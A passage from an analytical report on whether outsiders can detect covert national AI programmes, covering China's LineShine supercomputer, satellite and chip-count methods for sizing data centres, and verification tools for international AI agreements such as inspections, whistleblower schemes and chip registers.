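None of these papers revealed who made the chip. Dongarra's report lists the manufacturer and production process as "not stated". The analyst firm Jon Peddie Research has attributed the design to Huawei, and according to Tom's Hardware the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is the obvious candidate to have produced it, but nobody has confirmed either. This looks like selective publication, in which users could describe how fast the chip was but the centre withheld the names of suppliers that Washington could put under more pressure.

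Tom's Hardware also repeats a report that China developed LineShine without public funding. The Shenzhen records make this hard to believe, at least for the building. The city allocated the land to its science and technology commission, which the planning permit lists as the land user, and the 2026 list names a city bureau as one of the two bodies responsible for the project.

### Why 1,882 exaflops is not 856 LineShines

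In April 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said the country had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, compares this with the much smaller total for Chinese machines in the TOP500, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

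The biggest problem is the type of calculation. Scientists who simulate the weather usually need double precision, because small rounding errors build up. AI models tolerate rounder numbers, and a chip can process many more of them per second. Dongarra's figures for LineShine show how much this changes the result for a single machine:

| Way of counting LineShine's speed | Exaflops or equivalent |
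|---|---|
| Measured in the TOP500 test, 64-bit | 2.2 |
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 2.7 |
| Theoretical peak, 32-bit | 5.4 |
| Theoretical peak, 16-bit | 11 |
| Theoretical peak, 8-bit whole numbers | 40 |

The Star adjusts the ministry's total to the ranking's standard by dividing it by a number between 8 and 16, which gives roughly 120 to 230 exaflops. Even this is partly hypothetical, because many AI chips can hardly do double-precision calculations and could not produce 120 exaflops in the TOP500 test however their owners connected them.

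The two figures also cover different things. The ministry's total includes computers all over the country, most of which probably belong to cloud companies and data centres that would never enter the TOP500. It also probably measures the hardware's theoretical performance, while the TOP500 uses measured results from individual machines.

The ratio of 6,000 is also a poor measure of hidden computing power because it depends on which operators choose to submit results. At that ratio, the Chinese machines on the list would have totalled about 0.31 exaflops. One operator's submission of LineShine raised the total to about 2.5 exaflops, which cut the ratio to roughly 750.

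Comparing the total with AI chips is more informative. If the ministry counts 16-bit calculations, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do nearly one petaflop. That is about 11% of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, which is large but not surprising for China. The Star's headline uses the word "dark", which is odd for a total that a Chinese deputy minister announced in public. Outsiders can't see how much of this computing power belongs to the state or the army, or what they use it for.

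LineShine contributes little to this total. In a test closer to AI work, it came fourth with 7.9 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. Its first place in the ranking is good evidence that China can design a fast processor for scientific work, but much weaker evidence about its ability to train large AI models.

### The lithography prototype

The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, and the government was aiming for working chips in 2028.

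Chinese scientists had been publishing on EUV for years. An institute in Changchun had worked openly on the optics since the 2000s. Early in 2025, a team in Shanghai led by Lin Nan, who had worked on light sources at ASML, published an experiment that turned 3.42% of a laser's energy into usable EUV light. Anyone who followed this work could tell that China was trying to develop the main parts of an EUV machine, and that it had hired people who knew how ASML made them.

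The papers didn't show that anybody had put the parts together. Assembly is often the most secret step, and engineers can do it without producing a result that a journal would publish. Reuters learned about the prototype from people with knowledge of the project, at least about nine months after the prototype was finished. A reader of the open literature could have identified the right country, technology and some of the institutes, but would probably have thought the machine was further from completion than it was.

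### What made the work visible

Outside users did the most to expose the supercomputers. Among entries connected with the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, Dongarra counted 14 that used LineShine, on subjects from climate to drug discovery. The researchers needed to publish, and one of the scientists on the flame simulation was at a university in Japan. The centre could hardly have kept its machine secret while serving so many people. GCHQ's mathematicians had no outside users, and neither did the EUV prototype, which did not yet work well enough to have any.

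Scientists and governments also want credit for their work, which can lead them to reveal it. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) shows Lu receiving the award in Hamburg. Addison Snell, head of the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted LineShine and wanted recognition, but not that it was the fastest machine. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California, thought China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. A state that reveals a success for such reasons also chooses when to reveal it. LineShine's makers had less to lose than the owners of earlier machines, because they were already under sanctions and used Chinese processors.

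Large equipment is harder to hide than mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes earlier success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to the difficulty of getting the material and the visibility of large nuclear sites. In these cases, however, size alone revealed little. The EUV prototype took up most of a factory floor, but it took human sources to reveal it. LineShine's building was publicly known, but the evidence that it held a record-breaking computer came from papers.

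A military AI laboratory could lack the first two weaknesses, because its staff may be the only users of its models and may earn promotion without public credit. The Chinese supercomputers are therefore a better guide to what outsiders can learn about a shared national facility than about a closed military one.

Known cases also probably make secret programmes look more visible than they were, because programmes that left clues were more likely to be revealed. Suppose governments ran 100 secret programmes, of which 30 later became known. If 20 of those 30 had left clues in public sources, but only seven of the other 70 had, the known cases would suggest that two-thirds of secret programmes were visible in advance, when the true share was 27%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones while the unrevealed programmes remain secret.

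Hindsight makes even the known cases look easier to spot than they were. Anyone can now search for "LX2" and find the pilot system in an August 2025 paper about rocket flames. At the time, a reader would have had to pick that unfamiliar name out of the tens of thousands of papers posted that month, without knowing that it mattered.

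## Can chips, power and buildings expose a programme that publishes nothing?

The managers of a secret AI programme can forbid their staff to publish and keep outside users away, but they still need chips, electricity and buildings. Outsiders can spot very large data centres from space and estimate their computing power to within a factor of about two. They usually can't tell who is using the computers or what for, and a lot of AI research fits in buildings too ordinary to attract attention.

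### How analysts find and size a data centre

Epoch AI keeps a public database of 96 AI data centres, most of them in the United States. According to its *Methodology*, the search for a site usually starts with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. The buildings on one patch matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

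From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators and a nearby electrical substation. A warehouse is more likely to have trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which can list how many generators it has and how powerful they are. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the permit can hint at how much power the site needs, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Many governments don't put such permits online.

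Analysts can also use satellite and aerial images to check what companies say. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, the announcement was optimistic, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35.

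To estimate how much computing goes on inside, Epoch AI relies mainly on the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computers alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features visible in the image, such as the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to about 212 MW.

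Epoch AI can rarely check an estimate this well. It thinks its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. But its staff adjusted the model to fit some of the cases they used to check it, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar sites. It also fails if they misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was clearly impossible for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

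The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

Analysts seldom know which chips are inside a building, so Epoch AI usually assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then multiplies the number of chips by their speed and converts the result into H100-equivalents.

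### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. Huawei had already announced the campus, so the study tests whether outsiders can measure a data centre in China, but not whether they could have found it without the announcement.

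The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. That left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, which could support 286 MW of computers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then uses satellite images to work out which buildings were running. In one image, water vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while a satellite is recording different colours a moment apart. Epoch AI used such signs to date the opening of the first building to June 2025, the second to May 2026 and the third to August. It expects the fourth to open in December, because a local government notice suggested that its builders had finished in September.

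Nobody outside saw the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C does about 76% as much work as an H100. They estimated the total for the three working buildings at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

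Part of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how full the buildings are. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei has filled about 76% of its racks, because that is the reported figure for the whole Horinger district. If Huawei's own racks are full, the campus has almost a third more computing power than the estimate.

Other evidence suggests that the estimate is at least about right. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its estimate of 286 MW with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The district has 62 data centre projects at various stages. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that official local documents put the district's AI computing power at 146,000 petaflops. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, it equals the computing power of nearly 150,000 H100s,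 and Huawei's campus would account for a little over half of it.

The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on an exact number. Colossus 2, the xAI successor site now owned by SpaceX, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7% as much computing power, or 13% at the top of the estimated range. But the estimate is too uncertain to reveal a secret project inside the campus, such as one in which the army used 10,000 H100-equivalents.

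### The smallest site a satellite can find

A secret programme may also be much smaller than Horinger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) concludes that satellites can detect most data centres above about 10 MW, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, and that detection becomes much harder below that.

The reason is again cooling. A 10 MW data centre needs large cooling towers or chillers, but its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 MW, the data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

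Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load of 10 MW is noticeable, but factories and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. A load of around 0.1 MW would not stand out, because millions of businesses in the United States have one. Even the American government lacks good figures for individual data centres. On 27 November 2026 its Energy Information Administration proposed replacing its current estimates with an annual survey of data centres that use at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

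The 10 MW threshold rests largely on a small test from 2025 by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cut-off could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are undetectable, because a program that could spot half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

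Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They think it shows that 10 MW sites can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't be. More careful work might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The test may also overstate how easy large sites are to find. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists report says that satellite images are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch, and are better for following the construction of a known one. Epoch AI admits that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the threshold.

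The threshold is a level of power, so the amount of computing that fits under it depends on how efficient the chips are. By Epoch AI's figures, 10 MW runs about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger, because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. China's data centres are therefore easier to find than American ones with the same computing power. This difference will shrink as Huawei's chips become more efficient.

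All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Deliberate concealment weakens every method of detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten say there is little research on how much. They think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts who can't find every building can try to account for every chip instead. It helps that few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Estimates of total production are therefore fairly good, and analysts can subtract the chips whose owners they know to estimate how many are unaccounted for.

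Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how large a secret cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. A secret cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for, so their rough upper limit is a million chips.

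This limit is so high that it rules out very little. A million H100s would match Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre in Epoch AI's database. A single hidden cluster of that size is already implausible, because it would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the level at which satellite detection starts to work well. The limit is more useful as a cap on the total across all sites, since a million missing chips could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each, and many of those could escape notice.

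Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of a million chips is an estimate of how many would remain unaccounted for after tracing that nobody has yet done. Without that tracing, the limit would be 4.5 million, or 22% of the total. The estimate also assumes that the production figures are complete, which is harder to check for Chinese chips than for Nvidia's. If the total counts physical chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, the limit on computing power also depends on which chips are missing. A million of Nvidia's B300s have the computing power of 2.5 million H100s, while a million Ascend 910Cs have that of 760,000 H100s.

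The count also covers only specialised AI chips, so it would not include a supercomputer such as LineShine, which runs on general-purpose processors.

For a government programme, the most doubtful assumption is that a chip with a known owner is not part of a secret project. A company with a million traced chips could use 50,000 of them for a classified contract without increasing the number of chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the sites Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has since added more sites, and on 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one measures chips and the other computing power. About half of the world's AI computing power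 is probably at sites missing from the database, and most of it presumably belongs to ordinary businesses.

Estimates for China alone have similar problems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and the foreign computers that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The article then estimates that Chinese AI services need 2.8 million. The second estimate involved a lot of guesswork and came a day after the first was published, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if both are right, a few thousand chips in a military laboratory would make no visible difference to either.

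Governments could do better than outside researchers if they obtained the manufacturers' sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, argues that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for large purchases, but a sales record may not name the real user. C4ADS, for example, found chip buyers obscuring their military ties.

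### What a located building proves

Even if analysts find a data centre and measure it correctly, they learn only how much computing it could do. Epoch AI says that data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average. Chinese ones may use their chips much less. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, estimated that the country's computing centres used their AI chips less than 30% of the time on average, according to ABC Color. If that were true of Horinger, it would do the work of fewer than 25,000 fully used H100s. Vapour above a cooling tower shows that some of the computers are on, but not how busy they are.

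Identifying a site's user is often harder than measuring the site. Epoch AI estimated the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site almost perfectly, yet its *Google Omaha* lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google owns that site and is an American company that publishes a great deal, so the user of a Chinese site is unlikely to be easier to identify. In Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, Envision is building an 800 MW campus for two internet companies. Analysts have toured the campus and described its electrical equipment in detail, but Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* doesn't name either customer.

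A data centre's purpose is even harder to see. Computers produce heat whether they are training a new model or answering questions from the public. Rows of cooling towers in satellite images of Beijing Military City, where Webster suspects a secret AGI project, would be good evidence of a data centre. But the army could be using it to train an advanced model, sort drone video or run a command system.

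A building can still be useful evidence when analysts combine it with other information. If a named PLA unit had asked for several thousand AI chips and a new building with the right amount of cooling appeared at its base a year later, each finding would make the other more informative, though neither would show whether the resulting model was any good.

### Why outsiders overestimate training compute

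Analysts who know the size of a company's data centres often estimate how much computing the company used to train a model. They multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Companies rarely publish all of these numbers, so analysts have to guess some, and they can easily assume that a company used most of the computing it had.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those advanced the frontier. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of one of the world's most closely watched AI companies, they are unlikely to do better with a laboratory that publishes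 nothing.

Kaplan's figure also shows that the size of a computing site may reveal little about the quality of its models. Horinger's chips have a theoretical peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Assuming they ran at 40% of that speed, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. A site with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, would need about five months. Neither site could produce a model like Claude just by running for that long. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so a secret programme would also need those, suitable data and people who knew how to use it. It would also need computing power for experiments before the final run.

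An earlier example is DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that training it took 2.788 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about the same or worse, took 30.84 million on better chips. An analyst who assumed DeepSeek needed as much chip time as Meta would have overestimated elevenfold. Two thousand chips could have done the work in about two months while drawing roughly 2 MW, well below the 10 MW threshold. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, but the figures would have to be too low by a factor of five for the site to reach the threshold.

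### How little hardware some research needs

Research into better algorithms can be smaller still. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing each took to develop. It finds that about half could still have been developed under a limit of eight H100s.

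Eight H100 chips fit in one server. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. If half the important ideas in AI came from such clusters, a government could do much of its research without building anything an outsider would notice.

A secret laboratory with eight chips, however, might have a good idea without knowing that it was good. Engineers at leading companies report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large models. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations give different benefits in small and large training runs. To test its idea at scale, the laboratory would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

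Barnett's list isn't enough to show how much this matters. It contains only ideas that Meta and DeepSeek chose for large models, so it leaves out ideas that looked promising on eight chips but didn't turn out to be useful. It also counts each innovation equally, though some improved the models far more than others. And among the innovations that needed significant resources, the resources required doubled every year, so half may be too high a share for today's research. On the other hand, a secret laboratory doesn't have to test everything itself. It can read what companies publish about their large models and work on improving methods they have already shown to be useful.

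Many military projects, such as a ship detector, never need that scale, and purchasing records are more likely than satellite pictures to reveal them. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s, only twice Barnett's limit. They would draw about as much electricity as a few household ovens, and no satellite would have found them.

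## What could inspections and agreements verify?

Satellites and a count of the world's chips can both miss a laboratory with sixteen chips. Governments could learn more if they agreed to let each other question staff, enter buildings and read records. No such agreement covers AI yet. Researchers have worked out in some detail what one might contain, but mostly to limit the most powerful models rather than to expose ordinary military projects.

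### Declared and undeclared activity

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says the centre is used to forecast the weather. Inspectors know where to go and what they should find. They can count the chips, compare the logs with the electricity bill and rerun some of the forecasts.

Inspectors can also check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared forecasts took 6.9 million, the other 300,000 may have been idle or used for something secret. That is about a ninth of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, so secretly training a similar model would take about ten months of such gaps.

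None of this shows that the government has no *other* data centre. Inspectors looking for an undeclared one have no address to visit and no logs to compare, and no number of clean inspections can prove that the declaration is complete. As in Iraq, a search that finds nothing should lower suspicion only to the extent that it was likely to find a hidden site if one existed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work. To check declared work, a verifier has to establish that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier has to establish that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that there are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

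The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both kinds of checking. Member states declare relevant activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and give its inspectors access to records and staff. If one member suspects another is hiding something, it can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in that country, which the country has no right to refuse.

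According to Scher, no state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a government that does so makes a public accusation, may reveal how its suspicion arose, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The right may still deter cheating, but there is no record to show how well such an inspection would work against a state determined to hide something.

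Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START, relied heavily on national technical means such as satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Such methods suit missile silos, which are large and don't move. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few of them. Nuclear inspectors also search scientific literature, as they did in Egypt, and he thinks they could easily do the same for AI. He expects this to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, for instance by publishing forbidden research because they believe in it.

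### What the main proposals can detect

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Three use equipment and three use people:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Access it needs | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and data a chip used | Trusted chips, which may mean replacing existing ones | Some versions common, but not secure enough |
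| Taps on the network between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | Devices attached to the chips' connections | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Sensors on site, and a trusted computer to repeat some jobs | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches at known or secret sites | A safe way for staff to make contact | Could start soon |
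| Interviews | Breaches at known or secret sites | Meetings with staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Breaches at known or secret sites | No cooperation | Already in use by states |

Satellite pictures and open sources don't get a layer of their own. Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements, because they are less robust.

The equipment works mostly on data centres that inspectors already know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that inspectors put a tap on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each tap would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick some fingerprints and demand the original data, which a secure facility would check for forbidden work. The owner couldn't substitute innocent data, because its fingerprint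 wouldn't match. The aim is to stop anyone from sending the results of secret work out through the wires, though an employee might still carry them out on a drive.

These devices are some way off. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents only a first, high-level design, published so that readers can find its flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would take years of research. They also point out that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed to enter a data centre and count the chips don't need chips that can report their location.

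Scher lists the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues (2025) among the work on checking what known chips are doing. Such checks depend on the owner's cooperation and, by Scher's account, still need a lot of research. They would help verify that a declared data centre is being used as declared, but could not find a secret one.

Baker and colleagues say that a full version of each of the six layers could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. If a secret project had a 50% chance of escaping detection through each of whistleblowers, interviews and foreign spies, and these were independent, it would have a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. But a project with a few loyal staff in a closed base would be hard to penetrate by any of these methods, so its real chance of escape would be well above 12.5%.

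Scher's own catalogue, from June 2026, lists 28 methods that might help to enforce a harder kind of rule, limits on dangerous AI research. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have a coalition led by the United States and China impose these limits, along with limits on large training runs. Twelve of the methods apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five apply to the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Only eight concern covert projects, including having leaders tell everybody that breaking the rules is a serious offence.

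The methods for declared organisations are fairly intrusive. Full-time auditors might work inside AI companies, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could screen the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

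Inspecting a declared data centre could also reveal an undeclared laboratory. Suppose a secret group invents a better training method on a few hundred chips and then wants to use it on a large computer that inspectors monitor. If the inspectors review all training there for unfamiliar methods, they may notice one that no known researcher has invented. This fails if the group has enough chips of its own to train a large model, or never needs one.

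Another of Scher's methods is for the authorities to review sensitive research before publication. A treaty that used it would make the open literature a worse guide to what researchers were doing, because some papers would be withheld to comply with the treaty and not to hide a secret program. An analyst who noticed that papers were missing, as Flyorov did, would also have to rule out treaty review as the cause.

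### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. They need no new technology, and they can reveal things that satellite images can't show, such as what a building is for. The secret Chinese lithography machine became known because people talked about it.

How well this works depends heavily on the number of people who know. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of speaking out in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is:

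chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given year, a staff of 1,000 would almost certainly produce a leak within the year (99.3%), while a staff of 20 would have less than a 10% chance of doing so. The people running a real secret project also choose staff they trust and frighten the rest, so the actual chances would be lower. GCHQ's few cryptographers kept their discovery out of public view for 24 years.

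An agreement could try to raise *p*. Scher's proposal follows the American financial regulator's reward scheme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The scheme also lets them stay anonymous and protects them from retaliation. A state that broke an AI treaty would probably not pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to an engineer at a Chinese military institute.

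Rewards can also attract false reports, and informants can be unreliable even without them. British intelligence on Iraq, for example, relied heavily on two informants, one of them doubtful. A whistleblower's claim is most useful when it includes something others can check, such as an address, a delivery of chips or the names of colleagues.

None of this is in place for an AI treaty, and even American law is unsettled. In December 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin saw signs, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that whistleblower protections for AI staff might win very large majorities in Congress, but he was less sure of this than of support for chip export controls. Protecting employees who report their own company would also be only a start, because someone who reveals a classified government programme usually breaks the law.

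### Interviews

Inspectors can interview AI researchers rather than wait for someone to come forward. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could push the frontier of AI, which is few enough to interview. Inspectors could ask each person where they have worked since the agreement began, who else was there and what computers they used. They could then compare the answers with colleagues' answers and chip records.

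Interviews could explain why some researchers stopped publishing, which publication data can't show. If a professor stopped in 2027, an analyst can only guess whether the professor joined a start-up, took a management job or went to a secret laboratory. An interviewer could ask the professor and, if the answer is a start-up, check with the company.

Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign pressure, but an official from the suspected government would be in the room, so an honest researcher with something to reveal would have good reason to keep quiet.

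Better lie detectors would help, but current ones are poor. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, although scientists have not established that these work for screening. Suppose inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, of whom 50 worked on a secret project, with a machine that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. It would flag 40 members of the project and 995 innocent researchers, so only about 4% of the people flagged would be working on the project. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could be worth following up, which is true if inspectors are willing to investigate about a thousand people and do not punish them just for being flagged.

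Interviews and whistleblowers will also lose some value if AI systems take over AI research. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and computing power, but might later need only computing power. An AI system can't seek asylum as a human researcher could, and a state could delete its records. This is one reason he calls secret data centres the hardest problem for verification.

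### Registers of chips

A register would list every AI chip, its owner and its location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply of chips is easier to monitor. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so several small data centres could replace a large one. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

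To build the register, governments would count existing chips through owners' declarations and visits, and get the count of new chips from the factories. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the chips stayed where they were. Security cameras could do this now. A more advanced method would locate each chip by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 km of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place, so this method needs better security than most chips have.

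American authorities have already hidden location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers to find out whether smugglers were taking them to China, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). The trackers were mostly in the packaging, and officials used them only in shipments under investigation. They can help build a case against a smuggler but can't show where a chip is years later.

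A register of chips would be more useful than public estimates of who owns them, because inspectors could compare the manufacturer's records with the buyer's and then look for each chip. But the register would show only where a chip was, not whether its owner was using it for a classified contract.

### How much could a covert project do?

Whether a few missing chips matter depends on what a government could do with them. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, tried to work this out in a long scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

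The plan relies on the kind of register just described. Washington and Beijing would order chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and both would take part in the audits. They would trace existing chips through sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. The remaining 1.5% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's world total is about 257,000, enough for 25 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

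In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total goes to AI research and development, so open projects have roughly 200 times as much computing power for this work as the covert project. The group argues that computing power is a main driver of progress and that the covert project would therefore advance very slowly.

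The covert project could still copy other people's algorithms by spying or by reading about them, but it couldn't steal 100 million chips. Partly for this reason, progress under Plan A is meant to come from more chips instead of better algorithms.

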